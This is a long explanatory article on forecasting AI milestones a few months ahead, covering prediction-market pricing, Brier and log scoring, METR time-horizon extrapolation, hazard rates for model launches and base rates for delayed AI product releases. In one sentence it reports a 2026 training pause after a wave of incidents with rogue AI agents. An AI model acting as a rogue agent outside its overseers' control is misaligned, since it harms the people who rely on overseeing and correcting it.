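# Forecasting AI capability milestones a few months ahead, and why prediction-market traders disagree about them

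## Six-month AI milestones and the markets that price them

Traders and forecasters put probabilities on near-term AI milestones, which are specific, checkable capabilities, benchmark scores or releases. For example, they might estimate how likely a company is to release a certain model by the end of June, or how likely any AI system is to reach a set score on a test. The questions often run for about six months. Some people bet cash, some bet play money and some only publish a probability. People who follow the same news often arrive at very different odds.

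A milestone question needs a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends in YES or NO. It also needs a judge to apply the rules, who may be one person, a company's staff or a body of voters. Metaculus, a forecasting site, describes its criteria as "akin to a legal contract". If two careful readers understand the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

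### How a contract pays

A prediction market sells contracts on the outcome. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO contract does the reverse. Someone who buys YES at 30 cents risks 30 cents to win 70.

Whether that is a good purchase depends on the buyer's probability, *p*, and the price, *c*. The buyer gains 1 − *c* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected profit is *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*. At 30 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 45% expects to make 15 cents per contract. A trader who believes it is 20% expects to lose 10 cents, and would do better to buy NO at 70 cents. The general rule, given in Roughgarden's Stanford lecture notes *CS269I*, is to buy when the price is below your own probability and sell when it is above. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes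 it down until the two sides balance. That is why people read a 30-cent price as a chance of about 30%, though fees, limited funds and attitudes to risk also move prices.

On Polymarket, a large international market, prices come from users' offers rather than from a bookmaker. The first price appears when, for example, one user offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, which together make up the $1 that the winner will collect. After that, users trade through an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. The site normally displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. If those are 34 and 40 cents for YES, visitors see 37%, even though nobody is currently offering to trade at 37 cents.

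In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed 66% for the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, while YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3. Buying NO at that price makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below 62.7%. Traders who put it between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to buy either side, so the displayed figure was consistent with a range of beliefs more than five points wide. When two sites show 64% and 67% for the same event, their traders may therefore not disagree.

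### Four places to forecast

Manifold uses a play-money currency called mana. Users start with 1,000 mana, which they cannot convert to cash, and each correct share pays one mana. Anyone can write a question, and whoever writes it normally judges it, although moderators overturn verdicts in exceptional cases. An automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price) takes the other side of trades, so traders need not wait for another person to do so. If a question has little mana behind it, one large bet can move the probability a lot. Play money still gives people a reason to be right. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls it "a reputation system in disguise", since a trader's profits are evidence of skill.

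Polymarket users bet real money against one another, and their bets settle on a blockchain. The site sends US customers to a separate version. Anyone may propose how a market should resolve by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. After two successive challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome. According to Polymarket, a disputed verdict takes four to six days in all. Voters on the losing side forfeit UMA to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that this gives each voter a motive to vote as they expect the others to, and that the truth is usually the obvious answer for them to agree on.

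Kalshi operates under the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and decides outcomes itself. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, its staff apply the contract's rules to a source named in the contract, which takes from one hour to more than twelve. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, put the exchange's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion. Most of the activity on such exchanges has little to do with technology. Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The market on Anthropic's valuation, by comparison, had drawn about $319,000.

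Metaculus has no trading. Users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A 30% forecast there is roughly the middle opinion of the people who answered. On Polymarket, 30% is the price at which buying and selling balance, and a wealthy or very confident trader can move it by betting more. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the site's questions. They can also declare a question Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if one of its assumptions fails.

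### Scoring a forecast

One outcome is not enough to judge a 30% forecast, but two measures help over many questions. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

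Ana, Ben and Carla forecast the same ten milestone questions, three of which end in YES. Ana gives all ten 30%. Her calibration is perfect, and her Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives 60% to five questions, including the three that come true, and 0% to the rest. His calibration is also perfect, but he gets a better score of 0.12 because he could tell which milestones were more likely. Carla gives all ten 60% and scores 0.30, worse than if she had answered 50% throughout. Her probabilities implied that six milestones would be reached, but only three were, so her forecasts were too high overall.

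The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes *p* but reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six scores higher on average by reporting 5%.

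Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability, which penalize confident mistakes much more heavily than Brier scores do. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a log score of −4.6, and one who gives 99.9% gets −6.9. The corresponding Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998.

A milestone question with a 30 June deadline can resolve YES on any day before then, but it can usually resolve NO only when the deadline passes. Without a correction, forecasters could start near 100% and drop later to get good scores whenever the event came early. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's full scheduled life, with zeros for the days after an early resolution. The same asymmetry can mislead anyone who tallies results before the deadline, because nearly all the June questions that have resolved by March will have resolved YES.

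### From the laboratory to the judge

Headlines about AI progress often conflate five events: a company develops a capability, the company demonstrates it, the company releases it, an outsider measures it, and a judge accepts that it meets the criteria.

Suppose a question opens on 1 January: "Will AI generate a ten-minute video with consistent characters and matching speech from one written prompt by 30 June?" An imaginary company then takes these steps.

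| Event | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | 10 March | An internal model makes such a video for the first time |
| Demonstrated | 20 May | The company posts three clips of its own choosing |
| Released | 24 June | Paying subscribers in the United States get access |
| Measured | 9 July | Independent testers report that the model succeeds on most prompts |
| Accepted | 14 July | The judge issues a verdict, after a dispute |

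The question's wording does not specify which of these dates counts. If existence is enough, the answer became YES in March, when nobody outside the company could have known it. If the criteria require public access, the company met the deadline by six days, at least in the United States. If they require an independent test result by the deadline, the answer is NO, even though the technology is the same. The date on which the judge resolves the question usually affects only when the winners are paid.

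*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public could use it. Staff apparently also had first use of GPT-5.5 at OpenAI and of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic, according to the same paper. A demonstration alone can move a market. When OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora in February 2024, a Manifold market on whether AI would make a pretty good full-length film by 2028 rose from about 30% to about 40%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024).

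Traders can also disagree about what counts as a release. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it the first model other than GPT-2 to be withheld at first, and attributed the decision to its ability to find security holes in essentially all software. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners at first, while paying customers got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Traders betting on "Anthropic releases a Mythos model to the public" would have had reason to dispute whether this launch counted. They could also dispute where a model has to be available. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four companies and reports that some models reached the EU or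 UK late or never.

Some question writers allow for the delay between a model's release and its measurement by setting a separate deadline for each. METR, a research organisation, estimates AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered models released by 28 February and used whatever METR had reported by 30 April. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* also left two months for measurement after the release deadline. But Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* sets only one deadline, the end of the year, which applies to the measurement. A model released in mid-December counts only if METR publishes within about two weeks, so traders are partly forecasting METR's work schedule.

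### Why a few months is an unusual range

A forecast for 2035 is mostly about where the technology is heading, but the system that will decide a six-month question may already be in training, or finished and in use by the company's staff. GPT-4, for example, stayed inside OpenAI for six months. Outsiders then have to guess about a system that insiders can examine. This gap may widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment.

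A single release can also turn a question from a likely NO into a certain YES overnight. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven major laboratories: 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone. The latest six-month count is nearly six times the 2023 average of four. These counts overstate the number of chances for any particular milestone, since most releases have no bearing on it. A question about video might depend on what two or three companies do.

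Over a few months, the deadline matters as much as the direction of progress. Two forecasters may both feel sure that the ten-minute video is coming, but one expects it in mid-June and the other in mid-July. They would give almost the same answer about 2035, but for a 30 June deadline one would put the probability above 50% and the other below. Decisions unrelated to technical difficulty can also cause a delay of that length. A pause in training of a few weeks can move a release from June to July, though it barely changes a ten-year forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training, after a wave of incidents with rogue AI agents and an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked for a way to slow development if needed.

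When one trader puts the video question at 20% and another at 60%, you can't tell from the numbers alone what they disagree about. They may have different expectations of how good the next model will be or how quickly the company will ship it. They may also have read the criteria differently and be forecasting different events. One problem is finding the source of the disagreement. Another is finding out whether the mistakes cancel out over many questions, or whether forecasters consistently expect too much by the deadline, as Carla did, or too little.

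## Estimating the chance that a milestone arrives within six months

A trader at 20% and a trader at 60% can find out where they disagree if each writes down how they reached the number. Most forecasters use some mixture of three methods: they extend a measured trend to the deadline, give the event a certain chance of happening each month, or split it into steps and multiply the probabilities. The choice depends largely on the available information. Extending a trend suits a benchmark, which usually has years of scores. A monthly chance suits a product launch, where forecasters may know little beyond how much time is left. Splitting into steps suits a milestone like the ten-minute video, which needs several people to act in time.

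### Continuing a trend

Forecasters often extrapolate trends in METR's time horizons. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

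Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters plot the logarithm of the horizon against release dates, fit a line and extend it. If the best horizon is now *H*₀ and the doubling time is *D*, then after a time *t* the horizon should be *H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*). Reaching a target *H* within time *t* therefore requires a doubling time of at most *t* / log₂(*H*/*H*₀).

Manifold's market on the best 50% horizon by August 2026 started from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August 2025 and METR measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. The market counted models released by 31 August 2026, nearly 13 months later. Reaching 6 hours in that time takes 1.4 doublings, or one about every nine months. Reaching 8 hours takes 1.8, or one every seven months, and 12 hours takes 2.4, or one every 5.3 months. A trader who trusted the long-run rate of one doubling about every seven months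 would have expected a little over 8 hours.

Recent progress had been faster, though. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over the life of the market, those rates would give forecasts of 8.2, 9.8 and 16.8 hours, respectively. Three people could fit the same data correctly and make very different forecasts because they started their trend lines in different years.

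A single projected value doesn't give a probability. For that, a forecaster needs a spread of plausible rates. Suppose Dana thinks the doubling time is as likely to be above 170 days as below, with an 80% chance that it lies between 120 and 240. To reach 12 hours, it has to be about 162 days or less. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 162 days is 0.17 standard deviations below her median, so she gives 12 hours or more a 43% chance. Repeating the calculation for each boundary fills in the whole market:

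| Best horizon | Doubling time needed to reach the lower bound | Dana | October 2025 price | December 2025 price | February 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | – | 3% | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 9 months | 16% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 7 months | 37% | 27% | 27% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 5.3 months | 21% | 17% | 16% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 4.5 months | 15% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
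| 24 hours or more | 3.7 months | 7% | 9% | 4% | 5% |

In October, traders on Manifold gave a 16% chance of a result under 6 hours, while Dana gave 3%. She allowed only for uncertainty about the rate. But METR might not test the best model, its estimate might come out low by chance, or the laboratories might release nothing important in the summer. A forecaster who leaves out these possibilities will usually be too confident.

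Between mid-December and about 7 February, the combined price of the ranges from 12 hours upwards rose from 31% to 57%. During that time, METR published a new version of its measurements and added several models. Only 32 people had traded in the market by February, so a few of them could have moved the prices.

### From the February prices to the verdict

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a similar forecast from January 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, which it revised to about 12 in March after correcting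 a modelling mistake. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, by which time the long-run trend would have reached six or seven hours.

This looks like a jump of five or six months in one release, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was also compatible with no jump. The interval overlaps all six ranges in the August market.

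In March 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put about 70% on a doubling time under 4.5 months and only 5% on one over seven months. A forecaster can use these prices as probabilities for different growth rates. Going from 12 hours to 24 in six months requires a doubling time of six months or less, and the prices for that range add up to 88%. Using that figure as the chance of reaching 24 hours means relying on the 12-hour starting point as well as the rate.

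On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR then stopped adding points to the chart, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) described Mythos as the last one. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, almost three weeks after the market closed.

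The judge's final choice is unconfirmed, but only a few outcomes are possible under the rules. If Mythos Preview counts and its estimate was above 16 hours, as the warning suggests, one of the top two ranges won. Traders had priced those at a combined 21% in February. However, the market covered models "released by August 31", and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. If the judge excluded it, the result depended on Opus 4.6, whose 12 hours are right on the boundary between two ranges. The rules also allowed N/A if METR stopped publishing a headline result and its later tests were too different to compare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ineligible because it came out three days after the cutoff. Bets on less than 8 hours lost under all of these outcomes except N/A.

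### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Many milestones concern a percentage score, which, unlike a time horizon, has an upper limit. A straight line extended from past scores will eventually pass 100%, and it will overestimate scores well before that, because the questions a model still fails near the top of a test tend to be the hard ones. Each extra point usually takes more improvement than the one before.

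Forecasters therefore convert the score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fit the line to those values and convert the result back to a score. A score of 50% becomes 0, and scores of 73%, 88% and 95% become about 1, 2 and 3. Above 50%, each additional unit of log-odds adds fewer percentage points to the score.

Suppose the best score on a test rose from 50% to 70% in six months, and traders are betting on whether it will reach 90% in the next six. Extending the percentages in a straight line gives exactly 90%, then 110% six months later. On the log-odds scale, the score rose from 0 to 0.85, so the same increase again would bring it to 1.69, or about 84%, and then to 93% six months later. A trader using the first method sees an even bet, while one using the second expects the score to fall six points short, though both assume that progress continues at the same pace.

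METR's original method estimates a model's log-odds of success on a task of length *t* as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where *p* is the probability of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* equals α/β.

If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, the real ceiling is near 95%, so even a log-odds trend line that approaches 100% will overestimate scores near the top.

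### Waiting for GPT-6

A launch date has no score to extrapolate. Forecasters can instead use a hazard rate, λ, the chance per month that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If λ stays constant, the chance of getting through *t* months without the event is exp(−λ*t*), and so

P = 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

Multiplying a milestone's monthly chance by six overstates the chance that it arrives within six months, because this counts the later months even in cases where the milestone has already arrived.

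In December 2025, Kubinec reported in *Prediction markets* that bettors gave OpenAI's GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026. With six months to go, λ is −ln(0.51)/6, or about 0.11 a month. If traders keep that rate and GPT-6 hasn't launched, the price should drop to 43% after one month, 29% after three and 11% after five. The price falls even without bad news because less time remains for a launch.

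The formula also gives the monthly rate implied by a later price. If the June contract had still stood at 49% at the start of May, the implied rate would have been about 0.34 a month, three times the original one. A credible leak might justify that increase. Without one, the price would suggest that traders had forgotten to lower their odds as the deadline approached.

Uncertainty about λ makes the price fall slightly faster as time passes without the milestone. A trader who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20 a month starts at 48% for six months. Three months without the milestone are evidence for the slower rate, so the trader's price should then be 26%, compared with 28% for someone who also started at 48% but was sure of a single rate.

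OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That was about two months after the end of June, so a contract with that deadline would have paid NO. This doesn't make 49% a bad forecast. At a rate of 0.11 a month, the average wait is about nine months, and the actual wait was a little over eight. On the same assumptions, the chance of an even longer wait was 40%.

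A forecaster should choose λ for the event named in the contract, whether that is an announcement or general access, because the two can happen on different days. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, told readers that they would have to wait to use it. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the following week. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans began receiving it a day after the announcement.

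The chance also depends on what the new model has to be called. METR's list of tested models includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 before GPT-6. The chance that OpenAI would release some new model in a given month was high throughout, but the chance that it would release one called GPT-6 was much lower. Someone who estimated λ from the company's whole release history would have paid far too much for the June contract.

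A constant rate also assumes that the company is as likely to launch a model the week after its last release as a year later. Companies need time to train and test a successor, so releases tend to come in cycles. For example, a company might have launched a model on 1 January and be equally likely to launch the next at any time between 1 May and 1 September, with the question's deadline on 30 June.

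| No launch by | Constant rate | Release cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 49% | 50% |
| 1 February | 43% | 50% |
| 1 March | 36% | 50% |
| 1 April | 29% | 50% |
| 1 May | 20% | 50% |
| 1 June | 11% | 33% |

The two traders' estimates start one percentage point apart and are 30 points apart by 1 May, although neither trader has received any news. The trader who believes in the cycle learns nothing from the January to April silence, because under that belief it was certain anyway. The hazard rate in this example is zero until May, when it becomes 0.25 a month. It reaches 0.33 by 1 June and keeps rising until the launch. A trader who applies the constant rate will sell YES contracts worth 50 cents for 20.

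The cycle may be wrong. If the laboratory cancels a training run or spends longer on safety tests, a trader betting that a launch is "due" can lose money month after month. It is often hard to tell a cycle from a coincidence with only a handful of past launches.

### Multiplying the steps

Some milestones require several steps. For the ten-minute video, a company has to build a model that can make one, release the model by the deadline and have somebody outside the company confirm the result, and the judge has to accept the evidence. If the question requires all four steps, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

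| Step | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists in time | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The company releases it in time | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| An outside test confirms it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The judge accepts it | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All four | 34% | 55% |

Erik puts the chance at 34% and Farah puts it at 55%, so they could trade with each other at any price between 34 and 55 cents. Arguing about how quickly video models are improving wouldn't narrow this 21-point gap, because they already agree about the technology. They disagree about the company's schedule and about the judge, and each disagreement accounts for roughly half of the gap. If Erik adopted Farah's view on either one alone, his estimate would rise to about 43%.

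Someone posted the results of a rough poll of METR staff in the comments on Manifold's August METR market. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, provided METR was still reporting a measure comparable to its current one. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting such a measure. Multiplying the two gives about a 41% chance that both happen.

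Around 1 February, Manifold's companion market for the end of 2026 priced a horizon above 16 hours at 71%. Whether that was too high depends on how the judge would resolve the market if METR stopped publishing comparable figures. If the judge would cancel the bets, the chance of METR stopping doesn't affect the fair price, and someone who believes the poll should pay 68 cents for a YES share. That falls to 41 cents if the judge would rule NO for lack of a qualifying measurement. Traders seem to have either expected a cancellation or ignored the problem.

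METR had warned on its chart page that it might skip some model releases. It typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and by the summer it had still not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A trader who treats the forecast as a chain of conditions would say those models had met the first two but not the third, a published measurement.

A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into a long enough chain of steps, since ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. The usual mistake is to estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. If a company has finished a model in April, it has shown that it is on schedule, which should raise the chance of a release by June. Forecasters also tend to build a chain for only one company. If two companies each had Erik's 34% chance and their outcomes were independent,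 the chance that at least one would succeed would be 56%. The outcomes aren't fully independent, because the same judge would rule on both, so the combined chance is below 56% but still above 34%.

A forecaster can also combine these methods, for example by using trend extrapolation to estimate the chance that the capability exists, a hazard rate to estimate the chance of a release, and judgment for the remaining steps. An error in the trend will then affect the final estimate.

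### When the measurements change

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that its points measure the same thing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, covering public records on 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa starts from the premise that a model's score also depends on the version of the test, the instructions and tools given to the model, its computing budget and the method of marking, so the score can change even when the model does not.

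In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. A gap of one doubling on the old version became about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137 days, so the change of tasks explains most of the apparent acceleration. The change also affected the odds in the August market, which resolves on METR's headline figure. Reaching 12 hours from GPT-5's new score required a doubling every 7.3 months, compared with every 5.3 months from its old score.

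The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new version, METR's doubling time is 196 days if the line starts in 2019 (using old scores for the earliest models), 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At those rates, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a successor six months later with a horizon of about 23, 32 or 50 hours, respectively.

The software used to run the tests can also shift results. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new systems, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so chance may explain much of these differences, but a trader betting on an exact threshold still has to allow for them.

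Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They compared estimates of how hard each task was for AI with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models in the 2-to-30-minute range will partly reflect how difficulty changes with task length in METR's test.

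Data are scarce at the top of the range. METR's newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Some modelling choices matter less than the lack of data. METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

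Costa's audit shows why it is difficult to avoid these problems by extrapolating from something steadier, such as the computing power used in training. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 systems with openly available weights. Forecasters also can't easily check METR's results against other sources, because 52 of the audit's 71 substantive measurements came from METR's programme. If its tasks favour a certain kind of model, all 52 may share the error.

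### What extrapolation can still do

Errors in the measured level of a horizon need not affect its growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued that its forecast for the coming decade would hold even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, which makes a modest difference to a ten-year forecast. The same error would make a six-month forecast useless. The horizon grows by a factor of only 1.8 in six months, so even a twofold error in the starting point is larger than all the progress expected before the deadline.

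The long-run growth has held up well. METR got a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 with both versions of its task set, although the earliest scores are the same in each. It found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian criticized how the exponential growth is interpreted but did not challenge the growth itself.

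Manifold's traders were betting on the figure METR would publish, so a good forecast should account for any lasting quirks in METR's tasks. But the same quirks can mislead traders on questions about useful work, such as what engineers can delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures on real tasks inside two AI companies. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google.

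Costa accepts that forecasting remains possible, but asks forecasters to state what their numbers depend on, including the exact target, the version of the test, the setup of the model, how independent their sources are, and how they will check the method against later results. For the August market, a trader would have had to state which METR task set they were projecting, which year their trend line began, and what they would do if METR changed its tasks again. METR's task change in January moved GPT-5's score by 55% in one day.

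## How often announced AI products and predicted advances arrive on time

Erik gave the video company a 70% chance of releasing its model in time, and Farah gave it 90%. A base rate, meaning how often similar events happened in the past, would help check both estimates. Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, is harder than counting those cases.

People often confuse three kinds of claim about AI timing. A company may show a working product but make customers wait for it, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora. It may promise a date for a product nobody outside the company has seen, as Elon Musk did with Grok 3, a model from his company xAI. Or an executive may predict what AI in general will do, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did when he said AI would soon write 90% of code. The first two kinds depend on one company's schedule,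 while the third depends on a whole industry and usually has no agreed way to check it.

### Eleven announcements

The table covers eleven AI products that large companies announced between January 2024 and June 2026, at least a week before ordinary customers could use them. The delay is the time from the first public announcement until customers, free or paying, get general access in at least one major country. A test with selected users doesn't count as general access. Each product appears once, even if the company announced it again later.

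| Product | Shown first? | Announced | First promised date | Delivered | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Yes | 15 Feb 2024 | None | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 |
| GPT-4o voice mode | Yes | 13 May 2024 | "Coming weeks" | 24 Sep 2024 | 134 |
| Apple's upgraded Siri | Yes | 10 Jun 2024 | Within about a year | 14 Sep 2026 | 826 |
| Grok 3 | No | 1 Jul 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 Feb 2025 | 231 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20 Dec 2024 | Around the end of January | 31 Jan 2025 | 42 |
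| o3 | Yes | 20 Dec 2024 | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | No | 12 Feb 2025 | Within months | 7 Aug 2025 | 176 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | No | 31 Mar 2025 | Within the year | 5 Aug 2025 | 127 |
| o4-mini | No | 4 Apr 2025 | "A couple of weeks" | 16 Apr 2025 | 12 |
| o3-pro | No | 16 Apr 2025 | A few weeks | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Apr 2026 | None | No public release | – |

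Three of the eleven (27%) arrived within three months and seven (64%) within six. Nine of ten arrived within twelve months, excluding Mythos Preview, which is less than a year old. The median wait was 134 days, about four and a half months.

These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, and long delays get more press coverage than short ones. Even if the sample were random, seven out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 85%. The cases are also related, since eight come from OpenAI and five of those (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) belong to a single product plan that the company revised.

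Anthropic never promised to sell Claude Mythos Preview, so it isn't late, but anyone who had bet on public access within six months would have lost. If Claude Fable 5 were treated as the same product, Mythos Preview would count as delivered.

Products that companies had demonstrated did not arrive sooner than the others. Three of the six demonstrated products arrived within six months, compared with four of the five others. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but one is plausible because a company can show a promising prototype at any stage, while it risks more by naming a date for something that is far from finished.

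### Promises and revised promises

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a model that could hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay. Paying users began getting its text and image features the same day, while the voice version was due to start rolling out "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024). Six weeks later, OpenAI postponed the small test it had planned for late June. In a statement published by 9to5Google (2024), it said it needed one more month to improve how the model refused certain content and to prepare its servers for millions of users. It now planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the fall.

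OpenAI kept the revised promise. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* dates the start of the test to 30 July, 78 days after the announcement, and the start of the full launch to 24 September, 134 days after the announcement and two days after the autumn equinox. The outcome of a contract on voice access within three months would therefore have depended on whether a small test counted.

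The reasoning model o3 followed a similar course. When OpenAI presented it on 20 December 2024, only safety researchers could apply to use it. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that the company had not confirmed a public release date, but Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to release o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly after. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January, as planned, but o3 took another eleven weeks.

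Meanwhile, OpenAI had decided to build o3 into GPT-5 and then changed its mind. On 4 April, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025), Altman said o3 and o4-mini would come out "probably in a couple of weeks". OpenAI (2025) released them 12 days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports that the plan changed because combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected and because the extra time could make GPT-5 much better.

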